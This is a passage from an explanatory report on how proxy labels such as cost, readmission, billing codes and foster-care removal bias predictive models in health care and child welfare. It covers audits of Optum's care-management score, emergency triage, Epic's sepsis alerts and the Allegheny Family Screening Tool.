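Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black. To see what would have happened without any further judgment, the researchers kept the enrollment rate at each score the same but picked the patients at random. That group was 18.3% Black, a difference small enough to be due to chance (*P* = 0.83). The enrolled patients also had no more illness than the random group, accounting for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions against 3.4%.

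Selection could have improved considerably without changing the scores. When the researchers again kept the enrollment rate at each score but chose the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions, the group was 26.9% Black and accounted for 6.4% of all active conditions. Ignoring the original scores and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health raised those figures a little further, to 29.2% and 7.6%.

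Enrollment depended on doctors, but also on which clinic a patient attended, whether the patient lived in a nursing home, whether their insurance had been continuous, and other factors that the data did not record. Some doctors may have picked out sicker patients who then never enrolled. Still, even with a human check in place, the hospital enrolled almost the same mix of patients that the scores alone would have produced.

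### The manufacturer's test of a new label

After completing the audit, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted Optum, which repeated the analysis on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients in that dataset had a combined 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. This is stronger evidence than a replication at a second hospital would have been, because it covers far more people and comes from a company with no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

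The researchers and the company then tried replacing future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, while keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The change did not require a new statistical method or any adjustment of the scores by race.

The 84% figure describes how well scores match recorded conditions in a dataset, not an improvement in anyone's health. An index built partly from predicted health would be expected to do well on that measure. Optum and the researchers did not enroll patients using the new scores and track their outcomes. When the audit ended, the two sides planned to develop a better predictor together and include it in a future version of the product. It is unclear what Optum eventually deployed.

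### Was cost a fair target?

An Optum spokesperson told Undark that the study "grossly mischaracterized" a cost-prediction algorithm because one health system had used it incorrectly. Optum recommended using the product to model future health care costs and said it was not meant to help doctors make decisions about care. Obermeyer agreed that the algorithm predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients, but denied that the health system was an exception. He said everyone knew that it predicted cost, and "everyone was very obviously using it to predict risk".

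The evidence on industry practice mostly supports him. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including Optum's, by how well they predicted cost. *How software infuses racism into U.S. health care* (Ross, 2020), an investigation for the health news site STAT, reported that at least half a dozen other common products predicted cost in a similar way. None of the developers of the most widely used systems warned buyers about racial disparities. The products were advertised as a way to direct resources to the neediest patients, so hospitals that used them for that purpose were doing what the marketing encouraged, even if this was a misuse.

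When the study came out, UnitedHealth offered another defense, which Fierce Healthcare reported in *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* (2019). The company welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", which nobody had disputed, but said the score was only one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, and that the most important was a doctor's knowledge of the patient's needs. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, also asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it, and said that good practice was to combine several kinds of information. But the hospital did involve its doctors, and the enrollment figures show that this made little difference.

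A better argument for the cost label is that the program was partly meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept this and call cost a reasonable choice on its face, since the patients with the largest future bills might have the most to gain. The review *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) also distinguishes developers who use cost as a proxy for need from those who explicitly want to find expensive patients and reduce total spending. For the second group, cost might seem to be the target itself.

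Even then, the hospital would want to find spending that it can prevent. A patient with a planned transplant will be very expensive whether or not a nurse calls every week. According to research that the audit cites, care management programs work mainly by preventing sudden crises that put patients in the hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Total cost combines the spending that the program is supposed to reduce with the spending it is supposed to increase.

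In the retraining experiment, the patients selected by the total-cost model accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, while those selected by the avoidable-cost model accounted for 21.5%. So a hospital that cared only about preventing expensive emergencies would still have done better with the avoidable-cost label, and its program would have been 21.0% Black instead of 14.1%. The patients selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 18.2%, so the hospital could have chosen sicker patients and still covered almost the same share of avoidable costs as with the total-cost model.

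These figures weaken the claim that the hospital faced a simple choice between saving money and treating Black patients fairly. They do not show how much money either model would have saved, because "avoidable" here means that the cost came from an emergency visit or a hospital stay, and a nurse could not have prevented all of those.

Cost is a good target for other purposes. An insurer deciding how much money to set aside needs to predict bills, including bills that are low because patients cannot get care. *Using massive health insurance claims data to predict very high-cost claimants* (2019) describes a model for identifying people likely to generate exceptionally large claims. The paper tests whether the model underpredicted the number of these people in areas with more minority residents and finds no evidence that it did. This test is sensible for a budgeting tool, but it would not show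 whether a hospital could fairly use the same scores to allocate nursing care, because it compared the model's predictions with spending and included no measure of illness.

### The trouble with counting diagnoses

The number of chronic conditions was both the audit's main measure of health and the label for its most successful model, which makes it the obvious alternative to cost, but it also has problems. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* points out that clinics use diagnosis codes mainly for billing and that the codes can be wrong. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) adds that a recorded diagnosis may depend on the clinician's judgment and the clinic's resources as well as on the disease.

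This weakness probably matters less to the audit's central finding than it first appears. If Black patients had less access to care, their records would be missing more diagnoses, and the true gap in health at a given score would be larger than the gap in the data. The laboratory results are harder to interpret because they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered tests. If doctors waited until Black patients were sicker before ordering a test, the results would exaggerate the gap. Both the diagnoses and the laboratory results show Black patients to be sicker, and this agreement is reassuring because the two measures could err in opposite directions.

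The weakness is more serious when a developer uses the count as a label. Like a cost model, a model trained to predict recorded conditions will give low scores to people whose illnesses go unrecorded. In the audit, this model selected far more Black patients than the cost model did, so it was less biased, but no one can tell from the same records how much bias remained. A simple count also gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. The researchers say that health has many dimensions and no single measure captures it precisely.

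Unequal records can also distort a model's inputs. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) examined a risk model that used family history, which medical records captured less completely for Black participants. The model underestimated their risk when race was left out. Adding race raised the Black share of the people in the top half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. In the reanalysis by Mhasawade and colleagues, by contrast, adding race to the spending model widened the gap in health, because the model used it to predict smaller bills. Whether race helps or harms as an input therefore depends a good deal on what the model is predicting.

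### After the audit

Within days, on October 25, 2019, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive about the product, Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. The letter called the results unlawful in New York regardless of intent. It is unclear how the state's inquiry ended.

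US senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, to the agency that runs Medicare, and to five large health companies. They asked the companies for details of the algorithms they used and of any safeguards against bias (*Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, Senator Ron Wyden's office). More recently, Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, argues that the leaders of health systems have the most direct influence because they decide what to buy and can demand information from vendors. Runquist also considers how well that advice would work as the federal government narrows its own requirements.

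Nobody seems to have repeated the full audit with another insurer or in another country. STAT's investigation raised the same concern about other products. In one case, a white patient scored four times as high as a Black patient in much the same health. But a single pair of patients cannot show how common such errors are, and the journalists did not have the combination of scores, inputs and outcomes that the hospital supplied for the full audit.

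Much of the later technical work reuses the original data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) used the audit's three labels to test a tool for detecting biased labels. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) trained new models on cost and on chronic conditions, then compared their predictions with each patient's actual number of conditions, which averaged 1.35. Training on chronic conditions instead of cost reduced the gap in error between Black and white patients by 0.47 conditions.

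The same analysis also found a gap between women and men, which the original audit had not examined. The new cost-trained model overestimated the number of conditions women had by 0.73 more than it did for men, so it tended to rank women above equally ill men. The gap was only 0.11 for Optum's own score, converted into a prediction of illness, and the model trained on health did not have it. Two models that both predict cost can therefore differ widely in how badly they misjudge a group, and a hospital that checked only for racial bias could miss a large error of another kind.

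Developers continued to build cost models after 2019, often with more attention to race. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost among patients* (2024) describes models for people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for those with low incomes. Its researchers knew that unequal access could distort records of health care use, and they tested whether removing race from the inputs would make the model underestimate risk for minority patients. But they tested their cost predictions for racial bias by comparing predicted with observed costs in each group, a check that Optum's product had already passed.

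Washington State still uses expected spending to decide who can get help from its Health Home program, which coordinates care for Medicaid clients with chronic conditions. The program started in 2013 and was still operating in March 2026, according to the Health Home Information Resource Center's *Medicaid Health Home State Profile* (2026). To qualify, a client must have one chronic condition and be at risk of another. The state measures that risk with a system called PRISM and requires a score of at least 1.5, according to *Chapter 22*, a manual from its Department of Social and Health Services (DSHS).

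A score of 1.5 means that the state expects a client's medical costs over the next year to be 50% higher than the average for disabled people on Medicaid, according to a Washington State Health Care Authority plan dated July 31, 2025. It does not mean that the client is 50% more likely than average to develop another illness. The program's legal rules, published by the Washington State Legislature, also define "risk score" as a measure of expected health care costs. The state openly says what its score predicts, while the hospital managers in the earlier example did not know what theirs predicted.

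The way the score is calculated may limit the harm. Washington State Health Care Authority's *Steps to Calculate a Medical Expenditure Risk Score* (2022) describes sorting a client's diagnoses and prescriptions into categories, keeping the most serious category within each disease group, and adding up weights for those categories, age and gender. Two people of the same age and gender with the same recorded diagnoses and prescriptions would therefore get the same score, even if one had received much less treatment and had smaller bills. This avoids one source of bias in Optum's product, which included detailed past costs among its inputs.

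It does not help a client whose illness no doctor has diagnosed or who never received a prescription. The weights may also favor conditions that are expensive to treat over those that coordinated care would help most. The state provides a separate eligibility tool for clients with too little data in PRISM, which should catch some of the people a claims-based score would miss. Finding out whether clients of different races with the same PRISM score are equally ill would require comparing scores with laboratory results and other health records, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

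## Hospital scores compared with what later happened to patients

Few researchers get the access that Obermeyer and colleagues had, and a more common design needs only ordinary hospital records. Researchers compare the priority each patient received with what happened to that patient over the following hours or days, and count how often the two disagree. Emergency departments suit this method because nurses record an urgency level on arrival and much of the treatment follows within hours.

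### The Emergency Severity Index

Most American emergency departments sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale. Level I is for patients who need lifesaving treatment immediately, and level II is for others at high risk. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many types of resources the patient will use, such as blood tests, X-rays or intravenous fluids. Two or more types means level III, one means level IV and none means level V. The nurse has little time to decide and works mainly from vital signs and the patient's own account.

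The lower three levels therefore depend more on expected workload than on how much danger the patient is in. *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (ACEP Now, 2023), written by the developers of a software triage aid, criticizes these levels for taking little account of the risk of a bad outcome. It adds that 50% to 70% of patients are placed in level III, where waits are long.

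On average, the scale separates sicker patients from healthier ones. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes a 2003 test of an early version in seven emergency departments. The hospitals admitted 83% of patients in the most urgent of the five levels and 4% of those in the least urgent. Within 60 days, 25% of patients in the most urgent level had died, compared with none in the least urgent. These averages are still compatible with many mistakes about individual patients.

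### An audit of five million visits

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) counted triage mistakes at 21 emergency departments run by Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses first ranked treatments by how critical they were, then wrote rules for judging each level. A level III patient who ended up on a ventilator, for example, counted as undertriaged, meaning that the nurse had assigned too low an urgency. A level II patient on a ventilator counted as undertriaged only if the treatment began within an hour of arrival. Patients in level II or III who used fewer than two types of resources counted as overtriaged. Clinicians who reviewed 200 records without seeing the results of these rules agreed with those results 96% of the time.

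The researchers applied the rules to 5,315,176 adult visits between 2016 and 2020. They estimated that nurses had mistriaged 32.2% of them, with 28.9% overtriaged and 3.3% undertriaged. About a third of the undertriaged visits (57,794) met a stricter definition meant to identify clinically important errors.

Of the patients who needed critical treatment, nurses placed only 65.9% in level I or II. The rest included people with strokes who needed clot-dissolving drugs but were in level IV, and people with septic shock, a life-threatening drop in blood pressure caused by infection, who were in level III. The undertriage rate was still only 3.3% because few patients in an emergency department are critically ill.

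After adjusting for vital signs, other illnesses, hospital and several other factors, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than white patients and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage. The triage levels nurses assigned were therefore less accurate for Black patients. Black men had a 41.0% higher risk of undertriage than white women. The risk of undertriage was also 36.7% higher for patients who had recently been in intensive care and 30.3% higher for those taking insulin or sulfonylureas, drugs that lower blood sugar.

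The result for diabetes drugs shows how hard it is to judge a nurse's decision from what happened later. In 11,984 of the undertriaged visits, the patient had received concentrated dextrose, a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. Some of these patients may have arrived with safe blood sugar that fell while they waited. The rules used treatment times to allow for changes after arrival, but the researchers say they could not fully account for unexpected deterioration.

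Treatment is also a proxy for urgency. If a nurse underestimates how sick a patient is and the doctors then make the same mistake, the patient gets little treatment and the audit counts the nurse's triage level as correct. If doctors make that mistake more often with Black patients, the true gap in undertriage is larger than 18.5%.

The overtriage figure is probably less reliable than the undertriage figure. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), two physicians checked 50 records of patients with one of three life-threatening conditions. They agreed with the rules on more than 95% of the cases classed as undertriaged or correctly triaged, but on fewer than half of those classed as overtriaged. Some of the patients had been diagnosed in the ambulance with a heart attack and passed through the emergency department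 on their way to a procedure. They used few of the department's resources, so the rules classed their level I rating as overtriage.

The same paper measured whether a low triage level delayed care. Among 480 patients with aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, doctors ordered a chest scan after about 46 minutes for undertriaged patients and 37 minutes for correctly triaged ones. Undertriaged patients also waited about an hour longer in the emergency department before moving on to further care. But for the most serious type of heart attack, the triage level made almost no difference to the timing of tests. Nurses at these hospitals follow a standing rule to get a rapid electrocardiogram for anyone who might be having a heart attack, so even patients with a low level get one within about five minutes. Hospitals can apparently use such rules to protect some patients from triage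 errors without making triage more accurate.

The Kaiser data predate version 5 of the index, which the Emergency Nurses Association released in 2023 with clearer instructions and material on bias. More recent reports on children describe even higher error rates. MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage?* reports that nurses in a Northern California system triaged 34.1% of children's visits correctly and undertriaged 7.4%. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Two-thirds of pediatric mental health triage scores inaccurate* (2026) reports that 57% of 74,564 mental or behavioral health visits at 15 emergency departments were overtriaged.

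### Copying nurses or predicting outcomes

Developers of triage software can easily obtain millions of nurses' levels to use as labels. A model that reproduced every level in the Kaiser records would score 100% on an ordinary accuracy test but leave a third of critically ill patients in the lower levels. Researchers also use nurses' levels to grade software that did not learn from them, such as the language model in the study described in *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024). In such a test, correctly spotting a patient whom the nurse missed counts as an error.

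The main alternative is to predict what happens to patients after triage. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in three emergency departments. It uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to estimate the chance of three outcomes: critical care (admission to intensive care or death in the hospital), emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the department, and admission to the hospital. If the chance of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the chance of admission to choose among levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation with a short explanation and can choose a different level.

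A nurse who underestimates a patient does not directly change these labels, since that patient may still go to intensive care. But the labels miss some urgent patients. Someone with a severe allergic reaction needs an injection within minutes and may go home the same evening without having any of the three outcomes. Severe pain is also urgent and often doesn't lead to admission. Admission also depends on doctors' habits, and a patient whom a doctor wrongly sends home is recorded in the training data as less urgent.

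Taylor and colleagues evaluated this system by comparing the 180 days before each site introduced it with the 180 days after. According to Levin and colleagues, who reused the data for an economic analysis, the share of patients in levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share in level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median visit became 19 minutes shorter, and the researchers attributed about 16 of those minutes to the software after adjusting for other changes. The three departments also handled 9.6% more visits.

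Those gains came largely from moving people to faster, less intensive treatment areas. That helps the patients who belong there and frees space for others, but shorter visits alone are not evidence that the software found more of the critically ill patients whom nurses had been missing. The study compared results before and after the sites introduced the software between 2021 and 2023, when hospitals were emerging from the pandemic, so the gains could also have other causes. Some of the people who wrote the economic analysis work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer.

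Studies that compare predictions with outcomes generally favor software. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) combined four studies of adult patients and found an average AUROC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the AI-assisted models scored 0.065 to 0.120 higher than conventional triage. Using assumed thresholds and rates of illness, they project that the software could prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits but cause 45 to 120 extra false alarms. Their findings on equity are also projections. They note that few of the models had been tested properly at other hospitals.

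Models can also predict admission more accurately than nurses. In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, summarized by epocrates, a model was right 85.4% of the time and nurses 81.6%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model did not improve it. Such forecasts can help a hospital prepare beds, but they are less useful for deciding whom to treat first, because a patient can need a bed without being in immediate danger.

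### A sepsis alert trained on bills

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, introduced a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates each patient's score several times an hour and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The alerts are meant to catch sepsis that staff have not yet noticed, since an alert about a patient already on antibiotics adds little.

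According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), Epic trained its sepsis prediction model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and set the time of onset as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Andrew Wong, who led the university's study of the model, told MedCity News (2021) that it had essentially learned which patients would be billed for sepsis. Patients were most likely to lose out if clinicians tended to miss their sepsis, because the training data counted such patients as not having it.

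The Michigan researchers tested the model on almost 40,000 hospitalizations, using a clinical definition of sepsis and excluding alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the model would probably have identified 183 patients in the study who might otherwise have been missed.

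Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* how much the result depends on timing. They evaluated the model three times on 77,582 hospitalizations at the same medical center, each time ignoring predictions made after a certain point.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
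| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment, the model did slightly worse than chance. Its inputs included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted on a suspicion of infection. Earlier predictions can be expected to be somewhat less accurate because they are based on less information, but they are the ones for which a hospital needs an alert. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the median alert in two county emergency departments came zero minutes before the onset of sepsis.

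### The newer label

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals train it on their own patients, and its label is Sepsis-3, a clinical definition common in research. Under this definition, a patient has sepsis if a standard score for organ function worsens by at least two points around the time of a suspected infection. Records don't directly measure suspicion, so researchers infer it from a laboratory culture ordered around the same time as antibiotics.

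The new version's label no longer depends on billing, and the new version performs better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version's ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers counted only the new version's predictions made before clinicians showed signs of recognizing sepsis, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

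The comparison somewhat favors the new version, because the researchers graded both versions on Sepsis-3 and only the new one was trained on it. A test with other definitions suggests that this does not fully explain the new version's results. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts health system. It scored 0.89 on Sepsis-3, 0.94 on a definition based on Medicare's quality measure and 0.85 on one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Sepsis-3 classified 5,832 encounters as sepsis, while the Medicare-based definition classified only 2,366.

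The new version also gave staff many false alarms despite its strong AUROC. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged in the four-system study did not have sepsis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but only 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. The second method is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to respond to a particular alert.

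Sepsis-3 as computed from records still depends on what clinicians do. Wong and colleagues note that their analysis left out sepsis unless clinicians ordered both cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose infection everyone overlooked is therefore a negative example in the new version's training data, as in the old one's. The researchers found no large differences in performance by race, sex or age beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. But they measured performance against the same label, so the result provides little evidence about groups whose sepsis clinicians miss more often.

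The definition may also set the onset too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Eight cases are too few to settle the right onset time. An alert also cannot always come that early, because some patients meet the definition soon after they arrive. At Emory Healthcare, one of the four systems in the 2026 comparison, half of the sepsis patients met it within 3.7 hours of arriving. Still, a model can predict Sepsis-3 a few hours in advance and alert clinicians later than they would have started treatment.

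Many hospitals have not yet switched to the new version. Epic reported that 78 health care organizations were using it in May 2025, and that 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using it in August. More than 100 organizations were still using the original.

### Readmission as a measure of need

Hospitals also score patients who are about to go home, so that those at high risk can get extra follow-up. The target is a patient's need for support after discharge, and the usual label is whether the patient returns to a hospital within 30 days. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) examined four widely used or well-studied models, LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and Johns Hopkins ACG. HATRIX predicts any readmission, while the other three predict only unplanned ones.

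All four labels measure the use of care, which depends on illness but also on insurance, the resources of local hospitals and a patient's willingness to return. A patient who gets worse at home but cannot get back to the hospital counts as a success. A patient who dies at home in the first week also counts as a success, unless the developer handles deaths separately. The models would probably give low scores to future patients like these, and follow-up calls and visits would go instead to people who can return more easily.

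It is harder to say which groups the readmission label disadvantages overall. Black, Hispanic and poorer patients have higher than average readmission rates in the United States, but that doesn't show that the label fully captures their needs. Black patients in the care management audit also had higher average costs, and the cost label still understated their needs. Finding out whether the same is true of readmission would require a separate measure of health.

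Wang and colleagues did not have such data. They read the published evidence on each model and answered a list of questions about how bias could enter, so they identified risks in the models' design but did not measure errors. They judged LACE and HOSPITAL the most likely to introduce bias and HATRIX the least. They also found that none of the earlier validation studies had compared the models' performance for Black and white patients. It is unclear whether any of the four models now uses a different label.

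### When treatment changes the outcome

All of these comparisons become harder to interpret once staff act on a score. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients who are all on course for organ failure, and prompt antibiotics prevent it in 30 of them. Those 30 never meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so the records show 70 correct alerts and 30 false alarms, whereas all 100 alerts would have counted as correct if treatment had prevented none of the cases.

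Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. If a patient's kidneys are failing for a reason unrelated to sepsis, an alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics just in case. The patient then meets the definition of sepsis, and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but note that the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably when the new version arrived and that staff had already been receiving alerts from the old one. This makes a large distortion less likely, though the rate could also have stayed steady because prevented cases and extra diagnoses roughly cancelled out.

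Care or delays after triage can also make a correct triage level look wrong. A patient whom a nurse places in level II may improve because a doctor came quickly, and then need so few resources that the visit looks overtriaged. Another patient may arrive in moderate condition, wait for hours in level III and deteriorate until they need a ventilator. That visit would look undertriaged in the records even if the nurse had correctly judged the patient's condition on arrival. Similarly, if a follow-up call keeps a high-risk patient well enough to avoid readmission, the patient's high readmission score looks like a mistake.

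Hospitals can avoid part of the problem by running a model silently. Dutta and colleagues stored a model's scores for almost six months without showing them to clinicians, so no alert could have influenced the outcomes. Clinicians still treated patients on their own judgment, so the records could not show what would have happened to anyone without treatment, or how much an alert would have helped. Measuring an alert's benefit requires giving alerts for some patients and withholding them for comparable others. Wong and colleagues would have preferred at least a silent test of both versions of the Epic model, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care.

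## Child welfare screening: what developers' records and outside reanalyses show

A child welfare agency may never learn whether a child was in danger, because neglect happens at home and much of it leaves no record. An agency that scores reports of neglect therefore has little to check the scores against, whereas a hospital usually learns within days how ill a patient was. The best-documented example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016. The county has published its developers' reports and given case records to outside researchers. These sources show how the developers chose their labels, why they abandoned one of them, and how the scores compare with children's later hospital visits.

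### From a phone call to a score

Teachers, neighbors and others call a hotline when they are worried about a child. State law requires an investigation if the caller alleges abuse or severe neglect. The county can decide whether to investigate less severe allegations. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), a summary from the county's Department of Human Services, gives neglect, truancy and parents' substance use as examples. In 2017, the county had this discretion over 11,751 of the 15,768 reports it received, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). Staff *screen in* the reports they accept for investigation and *screen out* those they dismiss. Between April 2010 and May 2016, they screened out 52% of the discretionary reports.

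Screeners could already look up a family's history in a county database that combines child welfare, jail, mental health and other records. But they had little time to read it all and no consistent way to weigh what they found. Once a screener enters the people named in a report, the tool analyzes their records and gives each child a score from 1 to 20.

The scores rank children against past cases. The developers sorted those cases by predicted probability and divided them into 20 equal groups, so a score of 20 means the child's predicted probability would have been in the top 5% of those cases. The screener sees only the highest score of any child in the report. If the county has only basic details, such as age and address, for everyone involved, the tool gives no score, which happened with about 10% of reports in early 2017. Investigators never see the score, according to a paper by Allegheny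 County DHS (2024).

### The two labels of version 1

The developers, led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, wanted to predict a child's risk of future abuse or neglect. They considered several labels in a 2017 report, which Allegheny County DHS republished in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Ideally, they would have had data on reported children whom the agency then left alone for two years, but no such data exist.

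Deaths and critical injuries from maltreatment are objective outcomes, but they were too rare to train a model on. Of the children named in calls between April 2010 and February 2015, only 21 suffered such a death or injury more than 50 days after the call. Official findings of maltreatment were also unusable because they lacked a very meaningful definition for discretionary reports.

The developers chose two labels and trained a separate model for each. *Re-referral* meant that someone reported the child again within two years of a report that staff had screened out. *Removal* meant that the child entered foster care within two years of a report that staff had screened in. The developers called removal "another proxy" for harm. In past reports, 53% of children screened out were re-referred within two years, and 13% of those screened in were in foster care.

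Screeners saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the older of two children scores 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, while the younger scores 7 and 11. The screener would have seen the 15, which predicted another phone call rather than removal.

Version 2 replaced the original in December 2018 and dropped the re-referral model. Vaithianathan and colleagues give four reasons. Children in custody disputes could get high scores because relatives kept calling about the same issue. Reporting was the most racially disproportionate stage of the process, so a model that predicted new reports tended to overrepresent Black children. Screeners increasingly felt that the reports with high re-referral scores were not the ones that needed investigating. Finally, when the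 developers compared the scores with hospital records, the re-referral model added no information about injuries beyond what the removal model provided.

The comparison with injuries is the most convincing reason because it uses a separate measure of harm. Screeners' impressions can be wrong, and a racial imbalance in a label does not by itself prove that the label is biased. A few months earlier, the county had defended re-referral in its FAQ, arguing that reports come from the community and are therefore independent of the agency. That was true, but re-referral can still be a poor measure of danger because it depends on who calls. An angry former spouse may call more often than a neighbor who has seen a hungry child.

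### Removal as a record of the agency's decisions

The county made a similar argument for removal. It considers removal "reasonably independent" of its child welfare system because a judge orders each placement and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. But the judge rules only on families the agency brings to court. If an investigator overlooks a dangerous home, the child's record shows no removal, just as a safe child's would. If a caseworker mistakes poverty for neglect and the court agrees, the record shows a removal. And if an investigation leads to help that makes a dangerous home safe, the family appears in the data to have been low-risk from the start.

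The developers, Vaithianathan and colleagues, acknowledge "valid concerns" that models of this kind predict how the child welfare system will respond instead of the underlying risk to the child.

The training data ties the model even more closely to past decisions. For version 2, the developers had 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014, one for each child in each report. They built the model from the 45,801 records in which staff had screened the child in, using about 70% to train it and the rest to test it. They left out the other 36,410 (44%).

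This is a less familiar form of the selective labels problem, because the county did know whether screened-out children later entered foster care. In the data for version 1, 5% of them did so within two years. But these children usually entered foster care only after a new report, so their outcomes partly reflected the decision to dismiss the earlier one. By leaving them out, the developers avoided training the model to copy that decision. The model therefore estimates how likely removal is after an investigation, based on families whom screeners had chosen to investigate, but the county applies it to every discretionary report. If screeners had acted on details from phone calls that are missing from the data, the model's estimates could be wrong for the kinds of families they used to dismiss, much as the ECG models' estimates were wrong for patients whom doctors had not tested.

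An ordinary accuracy test would not detect any of this. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.76 for predicting removal (0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others). The developers also admitted that they had overstated version 1's accuracy by letting siblings be split between the training and test data.

### The check against hospital records

To check whether the scores also reflected harm, the developers linked the county's records to those of UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. In the first version of this check, about a quarter of the 64,371 children named in reports had a matching record of an emergency visit or hospital stay.

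Children with higher removal scores were injured more often. Among children whose highest score was 20, 3.14% had visited the hospital because of a physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those whose highest score was 1. For accidental falls, the figures were much closer, at 5.25% and 3.79%. This pattern is consistent with the score reflecting violence in the home more than childhood accidents.

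The check on version 2 compared children in high-risk reports with all the others. A report counted as high-risk if any child scored above 17 and at least one child was aged 16 or younger. The table gives odds ratios for hospital visits after the report. A ratio of 1 means both groups had the same odds of a visit, and a higher ratio means the high-risk group had higher odds.

| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
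|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Cancer serves as a placebo test because neglect does not cause it in children. A link between high scores and cancer would suggest that the scores reflect something besides danger, such as how often a family uses this hospital or how easily the family's records can be matched. For all children together, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.95 to 1.61, which includes 1, the value for no link. For children who are not Black, the interval runs from 1.16 to 2.43 and excludes 1.

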